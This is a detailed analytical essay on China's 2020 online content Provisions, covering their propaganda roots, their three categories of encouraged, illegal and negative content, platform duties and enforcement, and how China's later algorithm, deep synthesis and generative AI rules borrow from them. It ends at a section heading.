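# China's 2020 provisions on online content and what its AI rules took from them

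## The Party's propaganda concepts and the regulator that wrote them into rules

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (the 2020 Provisions) are a Chinese regulation on what people and companies may publish online and what the state would like them to publish. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them in December 2019, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. They sort content into encouraged, illegal and "negative" information, and parts of this scheme appear again in China's later rules on artificial intelligence.

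Much of the vocabulary is older than the regulation. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), the Chinese text of the Provisions, defines governance of the online "ecosystem" as work that is rooted in core socialist values, spreads positive energy and deals with illegal and negative information. "Core socialist values" and "positive energy" are Communist Party propaganda terms with histories that are not apparent from their ordinary meanings.

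### Who sets the line and who issues the rules

The Propaganda Department of the Party's Central Committee, officially called the Publicity Department in English, sets the ideological line. Its history goes back to 1924. It determines national policy on culture, art and education, according to Global Voices' *A Look Inside China's Propaganda Bureaucracy* (2017). It also leads the officials who monitor and censor domestic news, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). The department works largely by giving instructions. In November 2008, for example, as the economy slowed, the propaganda chief Liu Yunshan told officials to prioritize economic propaganda and keep it positive.

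DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that the CAC has used its state name since 2017 to publish "departmental rules", a type of ministerial legislation that binds the public under China's Legislation Law. The 2020 Provisions are CAC Order No. 5, which the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, signed on 15 December 2019 without the Propaganda Department as a co-signatory.

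The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Propaganda Department are nonetheless closely related. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the State Internet Information Office inside its information office, which was the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. The new body's first director was also a vice director of the Propaganda Department. In 2014 the Party broke up the External Propaganda Office. Its internet arm became the office of a new cybersecurity group under Xi Jinping and took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China, while the rest merged into the Propaganda Department, according to Sinopsis' *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*.

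A reorganisation in 2018 made the CAC's double identity explicit. It is "a single institution with two nameplates". In the state it is the CAC, and in the Party it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The State Council's own notice listed it among the institutions directly under the Central Committee. Zhuang took over that August, and *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018), in the official weekly Beijing Review, reported that he was also deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The CAC's website later listed that post first, ahead of his two cyberspace titles. DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* points out that his first major essay in the job focused on propaganda and public opinion and had little on cybersecurity or the digital economy.

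The CAC is not a branch of the Propaganda Department. It answers to Xi's commission, and in its first years it struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, including the Propaganda Department, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The evidence supports a common origin, leaders and doctrine, but it does not show that the department drafted the 2020 Provisions. The CAC's legal standing is less settled than a ministry's. DigiChina notes that the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where one would expect "departmental rules", which leaves some doubt about what kind of law the CAC makes.

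### Guidance of public opinion and positive propaganda

"Guidance of public opinion" (舆论导向) means control of the media to keep public opinion in line with the Party. The term came out of the 1989 protests. On 6 May, with students on the streets of Beijing, Party general secretary Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials to "open things up just a bit". After the army crushed the movement on 4 June, a Party magazine blamed his words for sympathetic coverage that had swelled the protests. The Propaganda Department then ordered the press to "uphold correct guidance of public opinion", as Bandurski recounts in *Guidance of Public Opinion*, an entry in the dictionary of Party terms published by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Zhao's successor, Jiang Zemin, officially introduced the phrase in November 1989, according to the project.

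Jiang's speech to a Propaganda Department seminar for newspaper editors on 28 November 1989 shows the Party's reasoning. According to Beijing Review (1989), he called the media mouthpieces of the Party, the government and the people, and complained that some outlets had given the protest organisers a forum. Bandurski's definition of correct guidance has seven parts, none of which depends on whether a report is true. Among other things, media must promote Party policy, win the public over where its opinion differs from the Party's, and reject news that is not in the Party's interest. Xi kept the concept, and in a February 2016 speech quoted by the China Media Project, he called correct guidance the "heart and soul" of propaganda work.

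"Positive propaganda" (正面宣传为主, literally "positive propaganda as the main thing") is a narrower instruction about the balance of coverage. It has guided the Propaganda Department since at least 1984, according to Bandurski's *Emphasizing positive news*. Li Ruihuan, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, explained it to Party newspaper editors on 25 November 1989. According to Beijing Review's account of the speech (1989), he defined positive things as those that "encourage people to strive for the prosperity and strength of the nation", for the people's happiness and for social progress. Li allowed critical reports, but only as secondary to positive ones.

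Ji Bingxuan, a deputy propaganda minister, made the argument for this principle in 2004. He said that if each of China's more than 2,800 counties had a problem and the press reported them all, readers would imagine that problems were piling up everywhere, morale would slide and stability would suffer. Ji has a point, since many accurate reports can add up to a false picture. But reporting mostly good news distorts the picture too, and under this principle the Party decides what the true proportions are.

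### Core socialist values and positive energy

The core socialist values are an official list of twelve. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set them out in his report to the Party's Eighteenth Congress in November 2012:

- prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

*ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定* (Yamamoto (山本), 2021), a Japanese translation of the 2020 Provisions with a commentary, gives the list in full. According to the commentary, freedom on this list means freedom within "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which differs from freedom as a universal human right. The same presumably applies to democracy and the rule of law. Still, these are values that a citizen could invoke against an official, and nothing in the list itself requires news to be positive.

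The phrase "positive energy" (正能量) came from outside the Party. In 2012 the British psychologist Richard Wiseman's self-help book *Rip It Up* appeared in Chinese under the title *Positive Energy*, and a leading linguistics magazine rated the phrase the most popular of the year. According to *The Ideological Function of "Positive Energy" Discourse* (Triggs, 2019), it began to appear in headlines in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, in August 2012. Triggs read 540 articles from the newspaper's online edition, published between 2012 and 2016, with the phrase in their titles. The articles focused mainly on challenges to the Party's dominance, the social responsibility of ordinary people and the state's authority over the internet. Triggs coded every article alone and concedes that this leaves room for subjective interpretation.

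The phrase's popular origin was useful to the Party. Yang and Tang (2018), in *Positive energy*, attribute the state's relative success in taking over the catchphrase to its many meanings, which let officials tie their own meaning to the one people already liked. Xi said at an arts forum in October 2014 that cultural works should brim with positive energy. China Media Project's *Positive Energy*, which misdates the forum to 2013, defines the term as uplifting rather than critical messages, especially those that show the Party and government in a good light. The entry treats the term as similar to the older principle of positive news.

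Positive energy differs from positive propaganda mostly in who is expected to supply it. Positive propaganda was a duty of the news media. Under the 2020 Provisions, as the China Media Project observed when the final text came out, the state encourages everyone who makes, copies or posts content online to spread positive energy. In an interview that December, an unnamed CAC official said that the Provisions "clarify the concrete scope of positive energy information". Article 5 defines this loose phrase from a self-help book by listing seven kinds of encouraged information.

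### How the concepts treat a report of corruption

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports, before any Party body has announced a case, that a county official took bribes. The report fits the core socialist values well because it serves justice, the rule of law and integrity.

Positive propaganda allows critical reporting but ranks it second. The Party calls such journalism "supervision by public opinion". Jiang told the editors in 1989 that results and remedies should follow coverage of negative matters, so a paper that reported a problem would also have to report how the authorities fixed it. In January 1994 he added that supervision should help the Party and government solve real problems and safeguard stability. Xi, as a prefectural Party secretary in 1989, wanted the press to expose corruption, but under stronger Party leadership, according to the summary of his remarks in CSIS's *Grasping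 the Basis of Journalism*. Bandurski describes supervision as having been in tension with guidance since 1989.

The paper probably gets into trouble over guidance. By publishing first, it has kept the Party from controlling the timing and framing of the story. If readers conclude that the whole county government is rotten, the report has guided opinion the wrong way, however accurate it is.

The report also fails as positive energy. It gives readers someone to be angry at and nobody to admire, and officials now use "negative energy" for any criticism of the government, according to Quartz's *What do Chinese authorities want?*. The same facts would pass easily if they were rewritten as the story of how Party inspectors caught the man and recovered the money. The Provisions do not forbid content merely for lacking positive energy, so this failure does not make the report illegal, but it does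 mean the report is not content they encourage.

### The older legal method

For most of the internet's history in China, the main legal text on content left these ideas out. The State Council issued the Measures on Internet Information Services in September 2000, and their method was a bare list of prohibitions. Article 15, in the English text that WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, hosts, bars service providers from producing or spreading nine kinds of content:

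1. content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution
2. content that endangers state security, leaks state secrets, subverts state power or damages national unity
3. content that harms the dignity or interests of the state
4. incitement of ethnic hatred or discrimination, or damage to ethnic unity
5. sabotage of state religious policy, or the spreading of "heretical teachings or feudal superstitions"
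6. rumours, and content that disturbs social order or stability
7. obscenity, gambling, violence, murder or fear, and incitement to crime
8. insult, slander and other infringements of people's rights
9. anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit

Under Article 16, a provider that finds content on its site that "clearly" falls within the list must stop transmitting it at once, keep the records and report it to the authorities. A commercial provider that fails to do so can lose its permit in serious cases, and the authorities can shut down a non-commercial site.

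Several of the nine items are vague enough to cover almost any political criticism, but the law distinguishes only between listed and unlisted content. A provider that keeps listed material off its site has no duty to favour one lawful article over another. The Party conveyed its wishes about what people should read separately, through the Propaganda Department's instructions to editors. This worked for newspapers whose editors the Party appoints, but it was of little use with hundreds of millions of people posting for themselves.

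The two routes had begun to meet before 2019. Article 6 of the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, reprinted in Lanzhou University's handbook of internet laws, *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021), commits the state to promoting the spread of core socialist values. In September 2017 the CAC went further in its rules on online chat groups, quoted by Bandurski, which required both providers and users to "adhere to correct guidance", promote the values and protect a favourable "online ecology". Chinese internet law therefore already included the values as one aim among several before the 2020 Provisions made them the basis of the whole exercise. The commentary in Yamamoto goes too far in treating the language of values in Article 2 of the Provisions as new to that law.

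### The draft of September 2019

On 31 August 2019 the Party's Central Committee published a regulation on propaganda work, with a circular instructing Party organisations at every level to strengthen the Party's leadership over that work, according to Xinhua's *CPC issues regulation on publicity work* (2019). The CAC released the draft Provisions for public comment in September. The timing suggests that the regulation may have influenced the draft, but does not prove it.

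A commentary from the news app of *China Youth Daily*, the Communist Youth League's newspaper, called the "diversification of the agents" of governance one of the draft's most notable features. This meant that companies, industry bodies and ordinary users would all have a part alongside the state. The China Media Project linked this to Xi's interest in reviving the "mass line", the Mao-era practice of enlisting the public in the Party's work.

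The group found little substantive change between the draft and the final text, except that the CAC dropped the draft's fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious content violations. Article 35 of the 2020 Provisions instead applies the penalties in existing legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures of 2000, to platforms that carry illegal information or fail to guard against negative information.

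## The three categories of content and what platforms must do with each

Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the 2020 Provisions list the three categories of content, and all three address the "content producer". Article 41 defines this as any organisation or person that makes, copies or publishes content online, from a newspaper to someone posting holiday photos. Each list uses a different verb. The table condenses the Chinese text, with English wording based on Hao's translation, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2024).

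| Category | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged information (Article 5) | Producers are "encouraged" (鼓励) to make, copy and publish it | (1) Xi Jinping Thought and the path, theory, system and culture of Chinese socialism; (2) Party theory, policies and major central decisions; (3) economic and social achievements and the people's struggles; (4) core socialist values, good morals and the nation's uplifting spirit; (5) answers to public concerns that help guide people to consensus; (6) content that raises the influence of Chinese culture and shows the world a true, rounded China; (7) other tasteful, responsible content that praises truth, goodness and beauty or promotes unity and stability |
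| Illegal information (Article 6) | Producers "must not" (不得) make, copy or publish it | (1) opposition to the constitution's basic principles; (2) threats to national security or unity, leaks of state secrets, subversion; (3) harm to the state's honour or interests; (4) distortion or denial of the deeds of heroes and martyrs, or insults to them; (5) promotion of terrorism or extremism; (6) incitement of ethnic hatred or discrimination; (7) attacks on religious policy, promotion of cults and superstition; (8) rumours that disturb economic and social order; (9) obscenity, gambling, violence, murder, terror, incitement to crime; (10) insult, defamation, breach of privacy and other rights; (11) anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit |
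| Negative information (Article 7) | Producers must take measures to "prevent and resist" (防范和抵制) it | (1) exaggerated headlines that seriously mismatch the content; (2) hype about affairs, scandals and misdeeds; (3) improper comment on disasters and major accidents; (4) sexual suggestion; (5) gore, horror and cruelty that cause distress; (6) incitement of discrimination between groups or regions; (7) vulgar and kitsch content; (8) content that may lead minors into unsafe acts, antisocial behaviour or bad habits; (9) anything else with a bad effect on the online ecosystem |

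Article 6 repeats the nine prohibitions of the 2000 Measures with small changes of wording and adds two, one on heroes and martyrs and one on terrorism and extremism. Wang reports in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* that some observers see the item on heroes as an attempt to control how people tell China's history.

Article 7 goes further beyond the old law. Several of its items are milder versions of illegal ones: sexual suggestion rather than obscenity, gore rather than violence, regional discrimination rather than ethnic hatred. The English word "negative" is misleading here, because the Chinese term, 不良, is closer to "bad" or "unwholesome", and none of the nine items is bad news as such. Hao translates the term as "harmful" in Article 2, "adverse" in Article 7 and "unhealthy" in Article 20. Much of what people post, such as recipes and football scores, is on none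 of the three lists.

As of December 2026, the CAC does not appear to have amended the Provisions. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on Ecological Governance of Network Information*, an entry in an online database of Chinese law, lists them as valid. In November 2026, a review in the CAC's own magazine described them as the first regulation to put forward the concept of "ecosystem governance".

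The laws around the Provisions have changed more. An amended Cybersecurity Law revised the rules on legal liability, and the Provisions rely on that law for some of their penalties. Huanqiu reported that the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the 2000 Measures. It would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring together duties now spread across dozens of separate rules, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). Article 3 of the draft would commit internet services to core socialist values and a "positive and healthy" online ecosystem, wording very close to Article 8 of the Provisions. If the government adopts the draft, the parent regulation will contain language that the CAC first used in a ministerial rule.

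### The duties of platforms

Article 8 gives platforms the "primary responsibility" (主体责任) for managing content, a phrase Wang finds in every relevant regulation since 2017. In practice, this responsibility mainly concerns users' posts. Executives whom Wang interviewed between 2017 and 2022 confirmed that platforms generally do not moderate media organisations and government accounts, though keyword filters still apply to them. Under Article 9, a platform must appoint a person in charge of its content ecosystem and have systems for reviewing posts and comments, patrolling in real time and dealing with rumours. It must also offer a prominent way to complain (Article 16) and write an annual report on its work (Article 17).

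Under Article 10, which contains the main duty, a platform must not spread illegal information and must prevent and resist the spread of negative information. When it finds either kind, it must immediately take "disposal measures" in accordance with the law, keep records and report to the authorities. The 2000 Measures required a similar response only for illegal content.

The text does not define disposal measures. Article 34 requires platforms to remove illegal information promptly and to act against whoever posted it, with penalties ranging from a warning to closing the account. No equivalent article covers negative information. A platform could presumably comply by taking a lurid post off a trending list or limiting its reach. But deleting the post is simpler, and a platform that has to report it to a regulator has good reason to be strict.

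Article 11 concerns key positions. Its first paragraph "encourages" platforms to keep to mainstream values, improve their recommendation systems and actively show encouraged information in thirteen kinds of places. These include the first screen of a news site, trending lists, pop-ups, default search terms, the recommendation areas of shops and app stores, and the word suggestions of keyboard software. Products made specifically for minors are covered in full. The second paragraph says that platforms "must not" show negative information in any of these places. This is the only outright ban on negative information in the Provisions, and it applies only to these places.

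Under Article 12, a platform that personalises feeds by algorithm must use a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, and must provide for human intervention and user choice.

### Penalties, and whether platforms must spread positive energy

The penalties for platforms follow the duties closely, with one gap.

| Failure by the platform | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Spreading illegal information, not guarding against negative information, or not acting, recording and reporting (Article 10) | Penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 Measures and other legislation (Article 35) |
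| Showing negative information in a key position (Article 11, second paragraph) | A summons to a talk, a warning and an order to correct the fault by a deadline; for refusal or serious cases, suspension of updates and penalties under other laws (Article 36) |
| Using a recommendation model that does not meet Articles 10 and 11 (Article 12) | The same steps (Article 37) |
| Not showing encouraged information in key positions (Article 11, first paragraph) | None |

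Article 38 refers breaches by users to other legislation. Article 39 adds restrictions on online activity and bans from the industry for platforms, producers and users who "seriously" violate the Provisions. It is hard to see how these penalties could apply to the parts of the Provisions that only encourage something.

English summaries often miss that Article 11 encourages platforms to display positive content but does not require it. Harris Sliwoski's *China's Glorious New Internet Censorship*, a law firm's blog post, says that news sites "must" display good news on the front page. Wang first describes the Provisions as requiring platforms "actively" to distribute positive content, then a page later describes them, correctly, as encouraging platforms to display it.

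Article 12 requires a platform's model to meet the requirements of Article 11, but it is unclear what those are because half of Article 11 is encouragement. On a narrow reading, the only requirement is the ban in Article 11's second paragraph, so the model only has to keep negative information out of key positions. On a wide reading, the model must also favour encouraged information, and a platform whose model does not faces punishment under Article 37. The word "requirements" favours the narrow reading. However, Article 12 refers to the whole of Article 11, while Article 36 refers specifically to its second paragraph, so the drafters could have limited Article 12 in the same way. The text leaves the question open, and a cautious company would build for the wide reading.

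Platforms also face political pressure to promote positive energy. In a speech to the Politburo in November 2025, quoted by Yang Dong in the Party journal Qiushi a year later, Xi wanted officials to guide and restrain platforms so that they "consciously become spreaders of positive energy". In the same issue, Zhuang Rongwen, still the CAC's director, wrote of guiding platforms to play a larger part in spreading it. Licensed news services have a separate duty to keep to correct guidance of public opinion, under 2017 rules that Wang quotes. However, the Provisions themselves do not directly penalise a platform for failing to promote positive energy.

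### Three hard cases and the headlines of 2020

Article 7 covers clickbait only when the headline exaggerates and the content seriously fails to match it. The headline "Mayor's shocking secret" on an accurate report that the mayor keeps bees probably meets both conditions. A sensational headline may be acceptable if the story supports it. Summaries in English tend to omit the second condition.

The item on celebrity gossip concerns hyping it (炒作). A trending list with six entries about an actor's divorce looks very much like hype, though a single post about it arguably isn't. Gossip that is false or exposes someone's private life may be illegal information under the item on reputation and privacy.

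An angry post about a disaster is the hardest to classify, because its category depends on its tone and on what officials accept as true. Suppose a resident accurately writes that the warning sirens failed during a flood, and furiously blames the county government. Article 7 covers "improper" comment on disasters without defining "improper" or making an exception for accuracy. A lenient moderator could treat the failed sirens as fact rather than comment and leave the post up. But if officials dispute that the sirens failed, they can call the claim a rumour that disturbs social order, which would make the post illegal. A calm article about the same flood that reassures readers and helps them reach "consensus" is encouraged information.

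These cases show what was wrong with much of the early coverage. Business Insider's *China introduced a sweeping new law* (2020) ran under a headline that the law "bans people from posting all negative content online", although the article correctly listed the three categories. Harris Sliwoski told readers they were "prohibited from posting anything that might make people unhappy". Both statements are wrong. An accurate report of a factory closure is not negative information merely because it is depressing, and producers' duty to "prevent and resist" negative information is weaker than the "must not" that applies to illegal information. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology Goes Into Effect* (2020), a law firm's summary from the same month, distinguished between the categories.

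The headlines were more reasonable as predictions. A platform that must act on negative information and report it may well delete more than the law requires. Chinese users feared this too. On the day the Provisions took effect, one wrote on Weibo, a microblogging platform, "In the future there will be only good news, and no bad news".

### Vague or clarifying?

Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, called the conditions "distressingly vague and easily abused". According to Business Insider, he was criticizing the new conditions, not those borrowed from existing national security law. According to the China Media Project, the CAC official interviewed in December 2019 took the opposite view, saying that the Provisions clarify what counts as illegal information, harmful information and positive energy.

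The official has a case on encouraged information, because "positive energy" had been a slogan and Article 5 at least gives it seven headings. The case is weak on negative information. Six of the nine items in Article 7 include the word 等, "and the like", which leaves their lists of examples open, while Article 6 never uses the word. The last item of Article 6 covers other content prohibited by laws or administrative regulations, which a lawyer can in principle look up, but the last item of Article 7 covers anything else that is bad for the online ecosystem, without pointing to any law that defines it. Daum's criticism is right about Article 7, where most of the new conditions are. It also applies to parts of Article 6, such as "rumours" and the "honour" of the state, but those terms are vague in older law too.

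Eight agencies have since issued measures that overlap with the eighth item of Article 7 and define part of it more closely. The measures, in force since 1 March 2026, divide content that may affect minors' health into four types and describe the forms each takes, according to NetEase's (网易) *每日一词* column. A State Council regulation in force since January 2024 had already barred such content from home screens, pop-ups and trending lists, according to a briefing republished by Zhengzhou's city government (郑州市政府).

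David Bandurski, the director of the China Media Project, focuses more on whom the categories apply to than on how precise they are. In his reading, the Provisions enlist the whole of society in the Party's control of information, in keeping with the mass line. Under Jiang and Hu, he points out, nobody spelled out for the public what positive propaganda should contain. Article 5 does so for every content producer, at a time when the line between reading and publishing has blurred. He connects this with Xi's revival of the "Fengqiao experience", another Mao-era approach to social governance.

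Much of the text supports him. Article 2 counts internet users among those who carry out governance, Article 19 makes the administrators of chat groups responsible for what members post, and Article 20 encourages users to report illegal and negative information. Yue Jiang, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Voice of America in 2020 that platforms delete information if enough people report it. Around the time the Provisions took effect, fans of the actor Xiao Zhan reported fan fiction about him that they disliked, and Chinese users soon lost access to Archive of Our Own, the foreign site that hosted some of it. Harris Sliwoski, which recounts this, concedes that the timing may be a coincidence.

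Bandurski describes the ambition of the Provisions well, but their legal burden falls mainly on companies. Platforms must review, record, report and answer to the regulator, while users are invited to report.

### Enforcement since 2020

Early reports of enforcement can credit the Provisions with actions that predate them. *China's Provinces at Forefront of Online Censorship Enforcement* (Azeem, 2020), a Voice of America article, presents a campaign against pandemic "rumours" as the work of the new law. It describes provincial internet offices running debunking sites and officials in Henan claiming to have reviewers working around the clock. But the investigations it counts, of 385 people in Guangxi, 72 in Qinghai and 66 in Ningxia, date from January 2020, and Jiangxi announced a man's five-day detention on 28 February, all before the Provisions came into force. The Provisions also contain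 no detention power of their own and leave such punishment to other laws. The case of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police questioned after he warned colleagues about the virus, is likewise not a case under the Provisions, though it shows how officials can use the word "rumour" against a true statement.

The penalty against Xiaohongshu, a social media app also known as RedNote, is much better evidence. In September 2025 the CAC announced that the app's trending list had prominently featured several entries hyping celebrities' personal news and other undesirable content. The authorities summoned the company and ordered it to fix the problem, citing the 2020 Provisions and "other relevant regulations", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Xiaohongshu penalised by cyberspace authority over ‘trivial’ and 'negative' content*. MLex's *China's RedNote platform penalized for content management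 failures* (2025) reports that the Shanghai regulator imposed the penalty under the CAC's guidance. Xiaohongshu accepted the penalty and set up a task force for its trending list.

The regulator seems to have acted under Article 36, since it objected to content in a key position and used the measures that the article provides, a summons and an order to correct. But it also complained of "trivial" topics, which are not among the eight specific items of Article 7. They fit only under the catch-all about the online ecosystem, or under a generous reading of "hype". Yang (2025), in *China penalises popular app Xiaohongshu over content*, reported for the news agency AFP that the announcement also included "warnings and strict punishment" for the people in charge. Article 36 provides penalties for platforms and does not mention their managers, so this part presumably rested on the other regulations.

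The CAC also works through campaigns and lists. In August 2021 it issued a notice on "fan circles", the organised fan groups that compete to push stars up the rankings. DigiChina published a translation of the notice. *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors* (Xu, 2026) reports a "negative list" from early 2026 that forbids influencers 13 kinds of conduct.

### The multichannel rules of May 2026

Many influencers work through agencies, known as multi-channel networks (MCNs), that plan their content, find advertisers and distribute their videos across several platforms. The CAC published draft rules for these networks in January 2025. According to the China Media Project's *China Unveils New MCN Rules* (2025), the main aim was to keep the networks under political control. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 29 May 2026, and they took effect on 1 September.

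The three categories are recognisable in the later rules, which "encourage" positive energy content and set duties to manage illegal and harmful information, according to the CAC's statement, translated in GMT8 Press' *The State Internet Information Office and four other departments jointly published* (2026). More than six years after the Provisions, the regulator was still using the weaker verb for positive energy content.

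The rules regulate conduct more than earlier ones did, which Zhuang describes as part of a general shift from managing mainly content to managing content, conduct and actors together. They ban eleven practices, including fabricating topics to confuse the public, recycling old news to mislead it and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information", as Zheng reported in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*. "Negative" probably means unfavourable in the ordinary sense. If so, an agency could break the rule by compiling accurate reports about a company's accidents, if the regulator judged the act malicious. Zheng also reports that cyber police had punished two users for posts mocking a village official over "gold" earrings, but does not tie that case to the new rules.

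Platforms again do much of the enforcement. They must sign agreements with the agencies, tell the provincial internet regulator which ones have joined, and show the agency's name on each influencer's page. When an agency breaks the rules, platforms can warn it, restrict its accounts or stop it from earning money, and in serious cases close the accounts or blacklist it, according to CADE Project's *China introduces new rules for online content distribution services* (2026). Platforms must report some of these measures to the provincial authorities and any suspected crimes to the police.

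## Which parts of the categories the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules reuse

The rules for influencer agencies govern posts and videos that people make, much as the 2020 Provisions do, so it is not surprising that they keep the same categories. Rules on AI are a harder test. The claim that the categories became the template for them has three premises:

1. The AI rules sort content into encouraged, illegal and negative information, with a duty of different strength for each.
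2. They took this sorting from the 2020 Provisions and not from an older law.
3. The sorting is the main business of the AI rules.

An explicit cross-reference to the Provisions is the best evidence for the second premise. A later rule's reuse of a legal role that the Provisions defined is almost as good. Similar wording is weak evidence because Chinese regulations borrow heavily from one another, so two similar texts may both derive from a third. The legal bases named in the first article of each AI rule are not evidence either way, because they include only laws and State Council regulations, and the Provisions are a ministerial rule, which ranks below both.

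### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022, exactly two years after the Provisions did. They cover systems that rank, filter, personalise or generate information, and systems that dispatch workers.

*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives Article 9 in English and Chinese. The article treats illegal and negative information separately. A provider that finds illegal information must stop transmitting it, remove it, keep records and report it. A provider that finds negative information must deal with it under the "relevant provisions" on governance of the online content ecosystem. The Chinese phrase (网络信息内容生态治理有关规定) is the title of the 2020 Provisions with the word "relevant" added and without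 the marks that Chinese puts around the title of a law. It could in principle cover other rules on the subject, but it most obviously refers to the Provisions. None of the later AI rules discussed here refers to them as directly. The Provisions do not define the "disposal measures" they require against negative information, and the reference carries this problem into Article 9.

The algorithm rules change the treatment of encouraged information more. They split the first paragraph of the Provisions' Article 11 between two of their own articles and replace "encouraged" with "shall" (应当). Their Article 6 requires providers to uphold mainstream values and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Their Article 11 requires providers to actively present content that fits mainstream values on home screens, hot searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-ups. It also requires human intervention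 and user choice, both taken from Article 12 of the Provisions. Neither the 2000 Measures nor the Cybersecurity Law mentions home screens or pop-ups, so an older common source is unlikely.

However, the later rules do not reuse the list of seven kinds of encouraged information. The Provisions use that list to describe what platforms should promote in key positions. The algorithm rules give platforms a stronger duty to promote content but less guidance on what to promote, because they refer only to "mainstream value orientations" and do not define the term.

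Although mandatory, the duty is also weaker than "shall" suggests, because it is hard to say what penalty a platform would face for neglecting positive energy. Article 31 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of many other articles, but not of Articles 6 and 11, for which Article 32 refers officials to other laws, regulations and departmental rules. The 2020 Provisions, a natural place to look, contain no clear penalty for failing to show encouraged information. Their Article 37, on recommendation models, would cover this failure only on the wide reading of Article 12.

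The algorithm rules also apply the categories to records about users. Article 10 forbids providers from adding keywords from illegal or negative information to a user's interests, or using them as tags for recommending content. If a user lingers over gory crash footage, for example, an app may not record "gore" as an interest and recommend more. Article 18 forbids pushing content to minors that may lead them into unsafe acts or bad habits. This is close to the eighth item of negative information in the Provisions, but with "may not" in place of "prevent and resist".

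Much of the algorithm rules has no counterpart in the 2020 provisions. They give users a right to switch personalisation off, protect delivery workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, and ban unreasonable price differences between customers. Article 14 also forbids platforms to manipulate trending lists in ways that influence public opinion. This is in tension with Article 11, which requires platforms to favour mainstream values in the same lists. The distinction presumably depends on whose purpose the intervention serves.

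### Deep synthesis

The deep synthesis rules, in force since 10 January 2023, cover much more than the deepfakes they are best known for regulating. In the English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, Article 23's definition of the technology includes "question-and-answer dialogues", which covers chatbots.

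Article 10 requires providers to review what users put in and what the system produces. They must build a database of features for identifying illegal and negative content, a duty the algorithm rules had already introduced. When they find either kind, they must deal with it, keep records and report it, as platforms must under the 2020 Provisions. They must also act against the users involved, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. This goes further than the Provisions, which expressly require action against the person responsible only when the information is illegal.

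The deep synthesis rules do not define negative information, and neither the 2000 Measures nor the Cybersecurity Law lists it. An engineer who has to fill the database would need Article 7 of the Provisions to learn what belongs there. The rules implicitly borrow that article's list, and the duty to fill the database makes little sense without it.

The rules do not list encouraged information or mention "positive energy". Article 4 instead requires the correct political direction, public opinion orientation and values. This is the older doctrine of guidance, which was already in the CAC's 2017 rules on chat groups, so the drafters did not need to take it from the 2020 Provisions.

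Most of the remaining articles concern matters outside the categories. Providers must check users' real identities and label synthetic content that might mislead the public. If a service can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to get the edited person's consent.

### Generative AI

The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Their strongest link to the Provisions is Article 9, which makes companies that offer generative AI services bear responsibility as "producers of online information content", as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates it. Article 41 of the 2020 Provisions defines the same Chinese term (网络信息内容生产者).

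The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), made providers responsible as producers of the content their product generated. The final text replaced this wording with the Provisions' own term for content producers, and the change looks deliberate. In 2020 the term typically meant someone writing a post, but it now also covers a company whose model writes an answer. Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the Provisions address content producers, so the term brings in all three categories without naming them. However, Article 9 of the final text adds "in accordance with law" and does not specify which producer duties it covers.

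The measures themselves reuse much less of the categories. Article 5 returns to the weaker verb of the 2020 Provisions and "encourages" companies to generate "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content. It leaves out the Party theory and central policies at the top of the Provisions' list, and most of the article is about industrial applications and cooperation. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. It has no equivalent duty for negative information, a term the measures never use.

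Article 4(1) forbids "fake and harmful information", but the clause covers only content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. The Chinese word for "harmful" here is 有害. English readers may confuse the term with the Provisions' negative information (不良信息), which several translators also call "harmful".

Article 4(1) of the measures also covers core socialist values. The April draft required generated content to "embody" (体现) these values, while the final version requires those who provide and use the services to "uphold" (坚持) them. Taken literally, the draft rule would be absurd, since a recipe or a sorting function embodies neither patriotism nor the rule of law. The final wording applies to people and companies, who can comply without every output expressing a socialist value. In the Chinese text of the final measures, the words "must not generate" (不得生成) and the list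 of prohibited content come next. The English version on AGORA omits "must not generate", which leaves the list without a verb.

### Who is responsible for a vulgar joke?

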